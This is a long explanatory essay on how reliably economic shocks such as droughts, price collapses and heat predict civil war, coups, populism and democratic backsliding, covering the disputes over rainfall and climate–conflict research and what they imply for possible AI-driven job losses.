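# How reliably economic shocks predict political instability, and what this implies for job losses from AI

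## Economic shocks, political instability and what it means to predict

An economic shock is a sudden change in income, prices or employment that the people affected did not cause, such as a drought that ruins a harvest, a collapse in the price of coffee, or a surge of cheap imports that closes factories. Political instability covers civil war, coups, riots, mass protest and the weakening of democracy. Economists and political scientists have spent more than two decades measuring how often, and how strongly, such shocks lead to instability. Their results bear on whether to expect unrest or democratic decay if AI removes many jobs quickly, and on how anyone could know.

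Many people already expect AI to bring instability. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, foresees around two decades of social and financial instability as AI spreads through the economy, according to Kitson's *Gates warns of major economic consequences of artificial intelligence* (2026). In July 2026 more than 200 economists, researchers and technology leaders signed a list of risks that included "large-scale job displacement", meaning the loss of jobs because machines or AI systems now do the work, as reported in CPA Practice Advisor's *Economists, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Bring ‘Large-Scale Job Displacement’*. Tom Cunningham, one of the organisers, said "We are driving in the fog", acknowledging how little anyone can foresee (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026).

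Whether AI will cause large job losses is uncertain, and so is what would follow politically if it did. Researchers at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported in August 2026 that they saw no widespread displacement yet, although an employment gap for young workers that they link to AI had widened to 19 percent. Research on economic shocks can help only with the political question, and the answer to that depends heavily on the kind of instability being considered.

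### Five outcomes that people run together

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) provides the standard definitions of war. It defines an armed conflict as a dispute over government or territory in which two parties, at least one of them a government, use armed force and at least 25 people die in battle in a calendar year. If at least 1,000 people die in battle in a year, the conflict is a war. Civil war onset is the first year in which a conflict inside one country reaches 1,000 battle deaths.

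The death threshold affects how common civil conflict appears to be. *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti, 2004) covers 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999. Civil conflict occurred in 27 percent of its country-years (one country observed for one year) under the 25-death rule, but in only 17 percent under the 1,000-death rule. UCDP also restricts its conflict data to organised opponents with planned campaigns, which excludes spontaneous riots however many people they kill.

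A coup needs far fewer people. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt move by the military or other elites inside the state to unseat the sitting executive. The attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths, and most coups are bloodless. Student protests and riots in South Korea drove President Rhee to resign in 1960, but this was not a coup because nobody inside the government tried to seize power. Scholars have often counted other kinds of unrest as coups. In earlier lists of coups, Powell and Thyne found 153 entries that were insurgent fighting by their definition and 43 that were popular protests.

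The populist vote is the vote share of parties or candidates that set "the people" against a corrupt elite. According to Guriev (2024), economists used to associate populism with macroeconomic disasters in Latin America and adopted this definition from political scientists only after 2016. Elections are how democracies change governments peacefully, so a high populist vote is not instability in itself. It is relevant here because some populists, once in office, weaken the institutions that could remove them.

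That last process is democratic backsliding, which Haggard and Kaufman's *Backsliding* defines as the incremental erosion of democratic institutions, rules and norms by duly elected governments. A country may remain a democracy with weaker courts and a more compliant press, or it may become authoritarian. Haggard and Kaufman exclude coups, but Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* includes them because it defines backsliding as any state-led weakening or elimination of democratic institutions. Scholars can therefore disagree about whether backsliding is rising because they define it differently, and they also dispute how to measure it.

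One of these outcomes can lead to another. GlobalCapital's *Street fury a portent of global unrest if economies cannot generate jobs* describes recent protests in Nepal that toppled a prime minister, and protests in Madagascar over power and water shortages that ended in a coup by an elite military unit. But whatever causes one outcome won't necessarily cause the others, because they require different things. A rebellion has to feed and arm recruits for months, while a coup depends on a few officers and voting takes each person an hour.

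Studies of Africa have linked bad rainfall to both civil conflict and democratization. Miguel and colleagues found that poor growth caused by bad rainfall made civil conflict more likely. Brückner and Ciccone (2011), in *Rain and the Democratic Window of Opportunity*, found that democratic institutions also improved after bad rainfall. They estimated that a temporary 1 percent loss of income raised the probability of a transition to democracy by 1.3 percentage points. Critics have since reported that this result does not hold under several reasonable changes to the analysis, so it may not be right. But the two findings could both be true, and someone who had read only about conflict would have wrongly expected bad rainfall to weaken democracy.

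Researchers also haven't firmly established which outcomes share causes. Blattman and Miguel (2010), in *Civil War*, a review of the field, concede that researchers have largely "assumed rather than demonstrated" the distinction between civil war and other forms of instability. It is therefore safer to require separate evidence for each outcome.

### How a shock could lead to instability

Economists have worked most on the argument from opportunity cost, which is what a person gives up by doing one thing rather than another. Someone without work gives up much less by joining a militia than someone with a steady wage. Miguel and colleagues suggest that bad years let African militias recruit from a growing pool of underemployed young men. How long a shock lasts also matters. In a model by Chassang and Padró i Miquel that Blattman and Miguel review, a temporary slump raises the risk of conflict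 because people give up less income by fighting now, while the long-run value of victory stays the same. A permanent loss of income would also lower what people give up by fighting, but it would reduce the value of victory too.

A rival argument holds that people have more reason to fight when there are larger rents to capture, meaning income that comes from controlling a resource or the state rather than from work. Dube and Vargas (2013), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, found evidence for both arguments in Colombia. When coffee prices fell, wages fell and violence rose in the coffee-growing districts. When oil prices rose, local government revenue and violence both rose in the oil region. Whether violence increased when prices rose or when they fell depended on whether the money reached workers.

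If AI cut wages while making its owners and the state richer, people would give up less income by fighting and could gain more by winning, so both arguments would predict more conflict. But the models behind these arguments assume that nobody can enforce contracts and that armed groups can take whatever they can hold. It is very uncertain how well they apply to a rich country with a functioning police force.

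Grievance is the explanation most people think of first. In this account, inequality or living standards that fall short of expectations make people angry enough to act even when they stand to gain nothing personally. It is hard to test against opportunity cost because both predict instability when incomes fall. Miguel and colleagues say they could not separate the two because they lacked reliable data on inequality, poverty and urban unemployment in Africa.

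Economic shocks also reduce governments' tax revenue, which leaves them with weaker armies and worse roads and makes it easier for rebels to survive. Miguel and colleagues regard this as complementing the opportunity-cost channel, with the weak state as the background condition and the lack of work supplying recruits. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, have a different worry about revenue. States could remain rich but draw their money from taxes on AI profits instead of from their citizens' work, and so lose much of their reason to serve those citizens. On that account, democracy could decay without riots, so the absence of unrest would be poor evidence that democracy was healthy.

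Finally, someone has to exploit the discontent. In Haggard and Kaufman's account of backsliding, a society polarises, an autocrat uses the division to win both the executive and a legislative majority, and the new government then dismantles checks on its power one at a time. Economic stagnation and inequality can feed the polarisation, but they think ethnic, racial and religious divisions, and the split between cosmopolitans and nationalists, can matter as much or more. Many steps therefore separate a job loss from the capture of a court, and a party system that keeps autocrats from winning a majority can stop the process.

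### How researchers try to measure an effect

Poor countries have more civil wars than rich ones. Blattman and Miguel call this one of the most robust relationships in the literature, but warn against reading it as cause and effect, because war also makes countries poor. Looking at the economy in the year before a war does not fully solve this problem, because investors who expect a war leave early, which can cause a slump before the war starts. Bad government can also cause both poverty and war, even if neither causes the other.

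A causal effect is how much a shock changes an outcome when other things are held equal. To isolate it, researchers look for an instrument, a source of variation that changes the economy and affects the outcome only through the economy. Rainfall is the classic example. Conflict cannot cause a drought, and in the median African country in the data of Miguel and colleagues, farmers irrigated only 1 percent of cropland, so incomes depended on the weather. If conflict rises after dry years, the economy is a plausible reason. But the instrument fails if rain also affects conflict in another way, such as by washing out the roads that soldiers use, and no statistical test can fully rule that out.

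Country fixed effects control for lasting differences between countries by giving each its own baseline, so the analysis compares Kenya in a bad year with Kenya in a good year rather than with Botswana. Year fixed effects remove the shared effect of events that hit all countries at once, such as the end of the Cold War. Neither controls for something else that changed in one country at the same time as the shock.

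Studies often report effects per standard deviation, a measure of how far a quantity typically differs from its average. Annual growth in the African data averaged about minus 0.5 percent, with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. A five-point drop would be a severe recession in Germany, but it was an ordinary bad year in these African countries.

By the usual convention, a result is statistically significant if data at least as extreme would occur less than 5 percent of the time when there was no effect. A significant effect isn't necessarily large or important. Significance also depends on sample size, so a trivial effect can be significant in a huge sample and a large one can fail to be significant in a small sample.

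All of this depends on the specification, meaning the choice of variables, time lags, sample, controls and functional form. Researchers can make these choices sensibly and still disagree. In *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, Ciccone (2025) took one dataset of 118 low- and middle-income countries and built the index of crop prices in three ways, all used in the literature. Higher prices meant fewer new civil wars with two of the indexes but had no significant effect with the third, which lets the weight of each crop change over time.

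One way to get past such disputes is a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies. But it is vulnerable to publication bias, because statistically significant results are published more often than null results. Suppose twenty teams look for an effect that does not exist. On average, one of them will get a significant result at the 5 percent level by chance. If only that team publishes, the sole study in the literature will report an effect that does not exist.

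### A real effect can make a poor warning

Even if we knew that economic shocks cause political instability, we might not be able to predict it. Suppose, as an invented example, that the base rate of civil war onset across 1,000 country-years is 2 percent, meaning that this is how often civil war begins before we know anything about shocks. In 100 of those country-years, a shock raises the risk by half, to 3 percent.

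| | War begins | No war | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | 3 | 97 | 100 |
| No shock | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Total | 21 | 979 | 1,000 |

A 50% increase is a big effect by the standards of social science. Yet a forecaster who predicted war after every shock, and peace otherwise, would be wrong after 97 of every 100 shocks. The forecaster would also miss 18 of the 21 wars, because most wars begin in the far larger group of countries that had no shock. Overall, these forecasts would be right in 885 cases out of 1,000. Predicting peace everywhere, every year, would be right in 979 cases but miss every war, so raw accuracy is a bad way to judge forecasts of rare events.

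Effects of this kind are hard to detect in the first place. If the shocks did nothing, three or more wars would still follow 100 of them about one time in three. On a rough calculation, it would take some 12,000 country-years to have even odds of an effect this size reaching significance. Ciccone's panel, which runs from 1957 to 2007, has about 6,000. (He gets more out of each year by grading price changes by size instead of sorting years into shock and no shock.)

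Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010), themselves conflict researchers, observed in *The perils of policy by p-value* that large studies of conflict had produced many statistically significant results but little accurate guidance about where war would break out next. They recommended out-of-sample forecasts, which test a model's predictions on cases that were not used to build it.

*Not so average after all* (Radean and Beger, 2025) cautions that averages can also mislead by hiding differences between countries. The 3 percent in the table could mean that every country hit by a shock faces slightly more danger, or that 90 of the 100 face no extra danger while the risk for the other ten, perhaps those with weak armies and a recent war, rises from 2 percent to 12. The average effect is the same in both cases. But if a forecaster could identify those ten, warnings about them would come true about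 one time in eight instead of one time in thirty-three, and most of that improvement would come from knowing about the countries rather than the shock.

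## Rainfall and civil war in Africa

The best-known evidence that economic shocks cause civil conflict comes from rainfall in Africa. Miguel and colleagues measured rainfall growth, the change in a country's rainfall from one year to the next, across 743 country-years. They then tested whether conflict was more common after a drop in rainfall had slowed the economy.

They first estimated how much rainfall affects economic growth. Income per head grew about half a percentage point faster in a year with 10 percent more rain than the year before. They then compared only the part of growth that rainfall predicted with conflict. Each one-point drop in growth raised the probability of conflict in the following year by about 2.5 percentage points. A five-point drop therefore raised it by more than 12 points, nearly half the base rate of 27 percent.

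The effect was about the same size in democratic and undemocratic African countries, and in richer and poorer ones. But most of the 41 countries were poor and undemocratic, so Miguel and colleagues warn that this may not hold elsewhere. The same method would not work in Latin America or the industrialised countries, because rainfall there does not reliably affect economic growth.

Some of the paper's checks supported its result. This year's economy was unrelated to next year's rain, which cannot affect it. Dropping any single country left the estimate between 1.9 and 2.9 points.

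The size of the effect is harder to trust. A typical swing in rainfall, about 21 percent, changed growth by only one percentage point. Rain alone could hardly ever have caused a five-point drop, so the headline figure extrapolates far beyond the changes in growth that rain produced. The estimate is also imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the added risk from a five-point drop runs from 2 to 24 points. That range is probably too narrow, because rainfall is a weak instrument. Its F-statistic, which measures how strongly it predicts growth, was 4.5, and economists usually want at least 10.

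The main result also counts every year in which a conflict was under way, even if it had started long before. The estimates for civil war onset imply that a five-point drop in growth raises the risk of a new war that year by 14 percentage points, from a base rate of 4 percent. Few people would believe that an ordinary bad year more than quadruples the risk.

A direct comparison of growth and conflict, without rainfall as an instrument, showed almost no relationship. Miguel and colleagues suggest that errors in African income statistics hid the relationship, though they concede that some of their estimates cast doubt on this explanation. They also mention that bad income data may have made rainfall look less important to the economy than it was. If so, the same change in conflict would correspond to a larger change in income, and the study would overstate the effect of each percentage point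 of lost growth.

### Falling rain and low rain

Ciccone (2011) objected to the use of rainfall growth. African rainfall returns to normal quickly, so a wet year is almost no help in predicting the next year's rainfall. A drop in rainfall from one year to the next can therefore reflect either a drought in the second year or a return to normal after an unusually wet first year.

Rainfall growth last year is roughly last year's rain minus the rain of the year before. Suppose an analyst allows conflict to depend only on that difference. If more rain last year lowers the risk of conflict by some amount, more rain the year before must then raise it by the same amount. The choice of variable imposes this result, so the analysis does not test it.

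Suppose conflict depends only on rain two years earlier, with a coefficient of +0.1, so 10 percent more rain than normal raises the risk of conflict two years later by one percentage point. Suppose also that rain is independent from year to year. Four combinations of wet and dry years are then equally likely.

| Rain two years ago | Rain last year | Change between them | Risk of conflict now |
|---|---|---|---|
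| 10% above normal | 10% above normal | none | 1 point above normal |
| 10% above normal | 10% below normal | about −20% | 1 point above normal |
| 10% below normal | 10% above normal | about +20% | 1 point below normal |
| 10% below normal | 10% below normal | none | 1 point below normal |

In this example, last year's rain does not affect the risk of war. Yet the risk is one point above normal where rainfall dropped by 20 percent, normal on average where it did not change, and one point below normal where it rose by 20 percent. A regression, which fits the best line through the data, gives a coefficient of −0.05 on rainfall growth. This is half the size of the true coefficient because half of the variation in rainfall growth comes from last year's rain, which has no effect. Someone who saw only the last two columns would conclude that drought causes war, when drought actually makes war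 less likely two years later.

Miguel and colleagues included this year's rainfall growth as well as last year's, which changes the arithmetic a little. If α₀, α₁ and α₂ are the effects of rain this year, last year and two years ago, Ciccone shows that the coefficient on last year's rainfall growth will be

(α₀ + α₁ − 2α₂) / 3.

In the example, this formula gives −0.067, and the matching formula for this year's rainfall growth gives −0.033. Both are negative, even though more rain never reduces conflict in the example.

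Something similar seems to have happened in the real data. Ciccone estimated the effect of each year's rainfall separately, using the outbreak of conflict at the 25-death threshold as the outcome. The coefficients were −0.07 for the current year, −0.03 for the previous year and +0.16 for two years earlier. Only the last differed significantly from zero. If that effect were real and the other two were zero, his formulas would give coefficients of −0.05 and −0.10 for the two rainfall growth terms. The actual regression gives −0.06 and −0.12.

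### The reply and the answer to it

Miguel and Satyanath replied to Ciccone twice. In their longer reply, *Understanding Transitory Rainfall Shocks, Economic Growth and Civil Conflict* (2010), they responded to a draft of his comment and said he had used the wrong command in his statistical software. Correcting it left his disputed estimate at 0.087 but raised its standard error from 0.051 to 0.056, so the estimate was no longer significant at the 10 percent level. The complaint had some merit but did not settle much, because Ciccone's published comment reports standard errors calculated both ways, and the effect of rain two years earlier on outbreaks is significant at the 5 percent level with either.

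Miguel and Satyanath's complaint about old data was more serious. They used corrected conflict records running to 2007 and Ciccone's preferred measure, the level of rainfall. As in the original finding, low rainfall in the previous year was associated with more conflict, while rainfall two years earlier had no significant effect. But Ciccone then used newer releases of both the conflict and the rainfall data, running to 2009, and found no robust link in either direction.

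In their published reply, *Re-examining Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (2011), Miguel and Satyanath pointed out that the new releases of the data correlated with the old ones at only 0.85 for conflict and 0.89 for rain. They consider such coding choices a bigger problem than the choice between rainfall growth and rainfall levels. They are probably right, but this weakens their own result as much as Ciccone's. The relationship appears and disappears as researchers revise the records of past rain and wars, so it is a poor basis for forecasts.

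They also had a good reply to the finding that rain and war were not linked in the later data. After 1999, rain barely predicted African growth (the F-statistic was 0.8), perhaps because other sectors had outgrown farming. If rain no longer affected the economy, the absence of a link between rain and war is weak evidence about the effects of economic shocks.

Miguel and Satyanath reran the 2004 analysis with rainfall levels as the instruments. A one-point drop in growth raised the risk of conflict by 1.9 points instead of 2.55, with a p-value of 0.053, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. They also tested whether the last two years of rain had equal and opposite effects on the presence of conflict, and found coefficients of −0.115 and +0.110.

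In a June 2011 note, *Estimating the Effect of Transitory Economic Shocks on Civil Conflict*, Ciccone replied that neither coefficient was significantly different from zero, and that Miguel and Satyanath had left out the outbreak of conflict and the fact that a country at war last year is much more likely to be at war this year. Both sides read a lot into very noisy estimates. Ciccone goes too far when he says that Miguel and Satyanath's estimates reject the growth version, because an estimate of −0.115 with a standard error of 0.076 is compatible both with no effect and with the effect that Miguel and colleagues originally reported.

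Ciccone conceded that conflict was significantly more likely after one sequence, a wet year followed by a dry one. Miguel and Satyanath's explanation is that people react strongly to losses compared with what they recently had. That is plausible, but it changes the theory from opportunity cost to grievance, since people would be fighting because they are worse off than last year. The opportunity cost of joining a militia depends on what a farmer can earn now, so it should be the same in a dry year whether or not the year before was wet.

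The argument also applies to income. In the published version of the note, Ciccone (2013) estimates that 1 percent more rain raises income by 0.06 percent in the same year, by 0.04 percent after one year and not at all after two. Slow growth can therefore reflect either a bad harvest or a return to normal after a good one. When he separated temporary income shocks from the trend, lower income was associated with less conflict two years later, but those estimates are significant only at the 10 percent level, and one of his four versions shows no significant effect. They also rely on the same weak instrument, so his conclusion that bad years lower the risk of conflict is no more reliable than the 2004 claim that they raise it.

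Ciccone's algebra therefore stands, and the 2004 result cannot by itself show that drought causes civil conflict. Miguel and Satyanath showed that the evidence for the reverse is just as fragile. Neither side has shown that income shocks leave conflict unchanged. And because the income shocks from rain fade within two years, even a sound result would say little about workers who lose their occupation for good. (Commodity prices, which tend to stay high or low for longer, avoid this particular problem.)

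### Other ways that rain can affect conflict

Even with the right measure of rainfall, the method works only if rain affects conflict solely through the economy, which economists call the exclusion restriction. Miguel and colleagues considered several ways this could fail. Rain might wash out roads and keep the army from reaching rebels, but that would increase conflict in wet years, and they found less. A more serious concern is that rain might stop both sides from moving and fighting, which would make wet years more peaceful regardless of harvests. They found no effect of rain on the usable road network, but the standard error was five times the estimate, so they could have missed a large effect.

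Droughts also tend to bring heat, which may provoke violence directly. Miguel and colleagues answered that conflict rose a year after the shock, when any anger caused by the heat should have faded. But they found this delay only when they counted every conflict with at least 25 deaths. When they counted only those with at least 1,000, the significant effect came in the same year as the shock.

*Rainfall and conflict* (Sarsons, 2015) tests whether rain in India affects violence only through income. If it does, local rain should have little effect on violence in districts downstream of irrigation dams, where farmers do not depend on it. Jed Friedman described an early version of the study in the World Bank's *Economy, conflict, and rain revisited*. In rain-fed districts, good rain raised farm wages and there were fewer riots. In dam-fed districts, rain had no relation to wages, yet riots were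 still less common in rainy periods, perhaps because rain keeps people indoors.

This is strong evidence against using rainfall as an instrument for income when the outcome is rioting. It is weaker evidence against the African study, because an insurgency that lasts for years does not depend on the weather on a given day. Friedman adds that riots could have spread from rain-fed districts to their neighbours, and that Sarsons looked only at rain in the same year, while the main effect in the African study came a year later.

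Studies of irrigation elsewhere have found the opposite. In Indonesia, Gatti, Baylis and Crost (2021), in *Can Irrigation Infrastructure Mitigate the Effect of Rainfall Shocks on Conflict?*, found that low rain in the growing season cut farm output and increased conflict, and that the link was weaker in districts with irrigation. Hydropower dams, which do not water crops, did not weaken the link. Ballinger (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Irrigation on Kurdish Separatism in Southeastern Turkey*, found that conflict and insurgent recruitment fell after irrigation arrived, although irrigation may also have made farmers richer in wet years as well as dry ones. In India, Iyer and Topalova (2014) found that trade shocks affected crime in much the same way as rainfall shocks. Trade policy does not flood roads or keep people indoors, so lost income is the likely common cause.

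These studies make it likely that income is one channel in some places, but it is not the only one. Bhavnani and Lacina, in *The Effects of Weather-Induced Migration on Sons of the Soil Riots*, used bad weather in Indian migrants' home regions to show that migration causes riots where the migrants arrive. The local people who riot there may have lost no income. In sub-Saharan Africa, *Water scarcity and rioting* (2018) divided the map into squares about 55 kilometres across and found that unusually dry conditions raised the likelihood of a riot in a given month by 8.3 percent. Both sides of the dispute had called for such local data, but the study set out to test whether people fight over water itself, not whether lost wages lead to riots.

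The political scientist Jonathan Mellon counted the possible sources of this problem. Researchers have used weather as an instrument for many different variables, and each of those variables is another way weather might affect the outcome in someone else's study. His draft, discussed in the statistics blog post *Piranhas in the rain* (2020), lists 137 potential violations. Most may be trivial, since a variable matters only if it affects the outcome being studied. But researchers who use rain as an instrument for income, including those who have used it to link bad harvests to democratization, have to argue that the effects through other variables are negligible.

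Neighbouring countries also share their weather. In simulations, *Spurious Weather Effects* (2015) combined rainfall with unrelated outcomes whose trends, like the rainfall, were similar in nearby places. Standard tests found nonexistent effects in up to 99 percent of cases. Miguel and colleagues gave each country its own time trend and allowed for correlation between years within a country, but they treated neighbours such as Mali and Niger as independent when calculating standard errors. A drought across the Sahel that coincided with a regional wave of rebellion would have counted as several separate pieces of evidence.

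## Temperature and violent conflict

In 2009 Marshall Burke, Edward Miguel and three colleagues reported that civil war in Africa between 1981 and 2002 was more common in years that were warmer than usual. Halvard Buhaug, a political scientist at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, disputed this in 2010. He objected that they had counted a year as civil war only if it had at least 1,000 battle deaths, that war had become rarer in Africa after 2000 while temperatures kept rising, and that the result depended on country fixed effects.

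In their reply, *Climate and Civil War*, Burke, Dykema and colleagues (2010) were right to defend the fixed effects, because hotter countries are on average poorer and less democratic. Some of Buhaug's models also held the previous year's income constant. If heat causes war by making people poorer, this control removes the effect the analyst is looking for.

They also conceded that the link was weaker when they counted all conflicts with at least 25 deaths. It was not statistically significant from 2003 to 2008, when African incomes grew about six times as fast as before and there were few large wars. They noted, too, that heat seemed to have little effect on civil wars outside Africa. By October 2010, the finding therefore applied only to large wars on one continent over two decades. The relationship would have been little help in forecasting wars after 2002, although six years with few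 wars is a short test and growth may have made African countries less sensitive to heat.

### From 14 percent to 2.5 percent

Hsiang, Burke and Miguel (2013) combined 60 studies in *Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict*. They included only analyses that compared a place with itself at different times. When a study had not done this, they reanalysed its data if they could.

In studies of the period since 1950, the median estimate was that conflict between groups rose 14 percent above its usual level when a climate variable such as temperature changed by one standard deviation. Conflict between groups includes everything from riots and land invasions to civil war. For violence between individuals, such as assault, the median estimate was a 4 percent rise. One standard deviation in temperature is roughly 0.3°C over a whole year in an African country, or almost 3°C over a month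 in an American county, according to Climate Central. All 27 estimates for temperature from this period showed more conflict in warmer conditions.

The review *Climate and Conflict* (Burke, Hsiang and Miguel, 2014) put the average effect of temperature on group conflict at 11.3 percent. *New Evidence on the Economics of Climate and Conflict* (Burke, Ferguson and colleagues, 2024) used a far larger sample and found smaller effects that were still highly statistically significant.

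Burke, Hsiang and Miguel write in *Climate change and conflict*, a column for VoxDev and VoxEU, that a new analysis of 80 studies implies 4.9 to 9.8 percent more group conflict by 2050. Most places should warm by two to four standard deviations by then, so the increase is about 2.5 percent per standard deviation. *Does climate change cause conflict*, an International Growth Centre blog post, gives the same figure. But in slides for a March 2025 World Bank seminar, Burke and colleagues reported a median of 5 percent.

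| Year of analysis | Source | What the figure is | Rise in group conflict per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Hsiang and colleagues | Median, all climate variables | 13.6% |
| 2013 | Hsiang and colleagues | Weighted average, all climate variables | 11.1% |
| 2013 | Hsiang and colleagues | Weighted average, temperature only | 13.2% |
| 2014 | Burke and colleagues | Average, temperature only | 11.3% |
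| 2024 | Burke and colleagues | Median, temperature only | 5% |
| 2024 | Burke and colleagues | Implied by the projection for 2050 | about 2.5% |

The fall from 14 to 2.5 percent slightly exaggerates the change, because the 14 percent is a median and the 2.5 percent is probably a weighted average, which gives precise studies more weight. The median has fallen by more than 60 percent, and the weighted average by more than 75 percent. The column understates this fall when it calls the new estimates "somewhat smaller".

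The estimate for violence between individuals has changed little, from a weighted average of 2.3 percent in 2013 to about 1.9 percent implied by the new projection. In 2013, group conflict seemed almost five times as sensitive to the climate as individual violence, but now the two look similar. Most of the 2013 studies of individual violence used very large American samples, so it makes sense that their average was more stable.

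If the 2.5 percent is a weighted average, it is lower than the median because the most precise studies tend to find the smallest effects. Publication bias can produce this pattern, since a small study has to find a large effect to reach statistical significance. But the precise studies may also cover places where heat has less effect on conflict.

These percentages are relative to the base rate. If the risk of civil war is 2 percent a year, a 14 percent increase raises it to about 2.3 percent, and a 2.5 percent increase raises it to 2.05 percent. The smaller increase amounts to one extra war in 2,000 country-years, which is far too few for a warm year to serve as a warning.

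### The dispute over the 2013 estimate

In a 2014 commentary, long before the 2013 analysis was revised, Buhaug and a large group of colleagues objected that it treated its studies as independent although many covered the same wars. Of the 22 studies of modern group conflict, 19 included African countries, and more than half of those covered only sub-Saharan Africa after 1980. Ten studies of the same wars contain less information than ten studies of different wars, so the true margin of error is wider than the published one.

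Hsiang, Burke and Miguel (2014), in *Reconciling climate-conflict meta-analyses*, replied that they had already tested how correlation between studies would affect their result. The average effect would still be significant at the 5 percent level even if the results of every pair of studies had a correlation of 0.7. This is a good answer to the concern that the average might be zero, but it does not justify the standard error of 1.3 percentage points in the main text of the 2013 paper, which assumes the studies are independent. All 27 estimates agreed on the direction of the effect, but this is weaker evidence than it would be if the studies did not overlap.

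The critics also thought that the analysis pooled outcomes too different to average, such as land invasions, urban riots and civil wars. Hsiang and colleagues correctly replied that their statistical model allows the true effect to differ from study to study, and that they had reported how much it differed. But this does not make the average more useful to someone who wants to know the risk of civil war.

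The most serious objection concerned the choice of studies and indicators. For the country-level link between rainfall and civil conflict, the analysis used only the 2004 study by Miguel and his colleagues, even though Ciccone and others had reached different conclusions. It also took only one climate indicator from each study, often the one with the strongest effect. From one study of drought in Africa, for example, it used a significant result for a drought index and left out insignificant results for rainfall and temperature.

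Hsiang and colleagues answered that a meta-analysis should summarise the main result of each study, and that they had left out exact replications to avoid counting the same evidence twice. They also tested their result by adding imaginary studies identical to the least favourable one in their sample. Adding twenty, which nearly doubled the number of studies, lowered the average effect only from 11.1 to 8.2 percent. It would have taken more than 80 to make the average statistically insignificant.

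When the literature on group conflict actually doubled, from 21 studies to 47, the average fell much further than in the stress test. Many of the added studies came out later, so the drop does not prove that the 2013 selection was biased. But the test made the estimate look more secure than it was, and it did not address the choice of indicators within each study.

Buhaug and his colleagues also redid the analysis. They kept only studies of armed conflict between governments and organised groups, included all the main climate indicators, and looked at how the weather in one period affected conflict in the next. The median effect was 3.5 percent, which they judged indistinguishable from zero.

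That judgement rested on a statistical mistake. They had treated the range that contains 95 percent of the individual effects as the uncertainty about the average, which is much smaller. Hsiang and colleagues illustrate the difference with 100 people whose ages are spread evenly from 1 to 100. The average age is 50.5, with a confidence interval from about 45 to 56. Someone who used the range of individual ages would conclude that the average might be as low as 4 or as high as 96.

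A forecaster, however, needs the wider range, because it shows how much the effect could vary from place to place. In the 2013 analysis, the middle 90 percent of effects on group conflict ran from −5 to +32 percent, and about one in ten was below zero. So even if the average effect is positive, a hot year may have no effect on conflict in a given country, or may reduce it.

Hsiang and colleagues also found errors in the critics' code. One command treated "TI" and "ti" as different variables, and so dropped a study that had found a large effect of temperature. With the errors fixed, the delayed effect was 3.9 percent for all climate variables and 6.0 percent for temperature. They describe both as significant at the 1 percent level, but if the margins they report are standard errors, as in their 2013 paper, the p-values are closer to 0.02 and 0.04.

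The choice of time lag changed the results much more than the coding errors did. In the critics' own selection of studies, the average effect of climate on conflict was 10.0 percent in the same year and 3.9 percent a year later. The effect over both years together was only 4.1 percent, although it was 11.2 percent for temperature alone. The two-year effect is well below the sum of the single-year effects, presumably because the weight of each study changes with the effect being averaged. The estimate varies too much between reasonable specifications to be a sound basis for a forecast.

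The 2.5 percent from the 2024 update and the critics' 3.5 percent measure different things, so the first does not confirm the second. The 3.5 percent is a median, covers only armed conflict against governments, and leaves out any effect in the same year. The 2.5 percent is probably a weighted average, includes riots and communal violence, and draws on twice as many studies. Burke and colleagues note that analyses with more time lags tend to find larger effects, which is another reason not to compare figures with different lags. The critics were right to distrust the 14 percent, but they have not shown that the effect is zero, and the newer evidence suggests that it is small and positive.

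### Where researchers look for conflict

Researchers also tend to study violent places. Adams, Ide and colleagues (2018) estimated in *Sampling bias in climate–conflict research* that the literature mentions countries with more than 1,000 battle deaths almost three times as often as other countries, holding other factors constant, and found that it concentrates on a few accessible regions. They argue that this sampling bias leads the literature to overstate the link between climate and conflict, and leaves researchers unable to explain why many places hit by climate shocks stay peaceful.

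Levy (2018) replied that a biased choice of cases is no reason to lower the estimated effect. A study of a violent region can also find that climate hardly mattered. For example, one comparison of two Middle Eastern regions with similar climate stress but different levels of conflict concluded that people had exaggerated the role of climate.

Levy is right about the places researchers have studied. If an analysis compares Mali's hot years with its cooler ones, the country's high level of violence does not by itself distort the result. But the result can mislead when applied to a peaceful country. In a separate analysis of sub-Saharan Africa, Burke and colleagues found that heat had a far smaller effect on armed conflict in countries with higher incomes. Hsiang and colleagues acknowledged in 2013 that civil war is rare in rich countries and does not depend strongly on the climate there. An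 average effect estimated mostly from poor and violent countries will therefore be too high for rich and peaceful ones.

Mach, Kraan and colleagues (2019), in *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict*, interviewed 11 experts from both camps, including Burke and Buhaug, and then brought them together for a discussion. The experts agreed that climate had affected armed conflict within countries, and their best estimates were that it had influenced 3 to 20 percent of the risk over the past century. But they judged other causes, including low socioeconomic development and weak states, to be substantially more influential.

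Low development is an economic cause, but it is a lasting condition, not a shock. The experts' ranking is therefore compatible with the economy mattering a great deal for war and sudden changes in it mattering much less. The ranking summarizes opinion and adds no new data, but the experts' agreement is some evidence because they had spent years attacking each other's methods.

Average effects may also obscure thresholds. A study of conflicts from 1950 to 2023, published in May 2026, found that armed conflict was more likely during El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that brings drought to many regions. According to Inside Climate News' *Some Climate Shocks Can Increase the Likelihood of War*, the risk increased only once drought passed certain levels. If so, an average effect per standard deviation overstates the effect of mild shocks and understates that of extreme ones. The thresholds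 are uncertain, however, because the pattern changed with the size of the areas compared. Justin Mankin, one of the researchers, said that social, political and economic factors have far more influence on the risk of conflict than climate does.

### How much of the effect is economic

There is good evidence that heat and drought lead to conflict partly by destroying crops. *Climate change, natural resources, and conflict* (Vanden Eynde and Vargas, 2025) describes a study by Harari and La Ferrara that matched droughts across Africa to the growing calendar of local crops. Droughts led to conflict only when they came at a time that damaged the harvest, which is hard to explain if dry weather makes people violent more directly.

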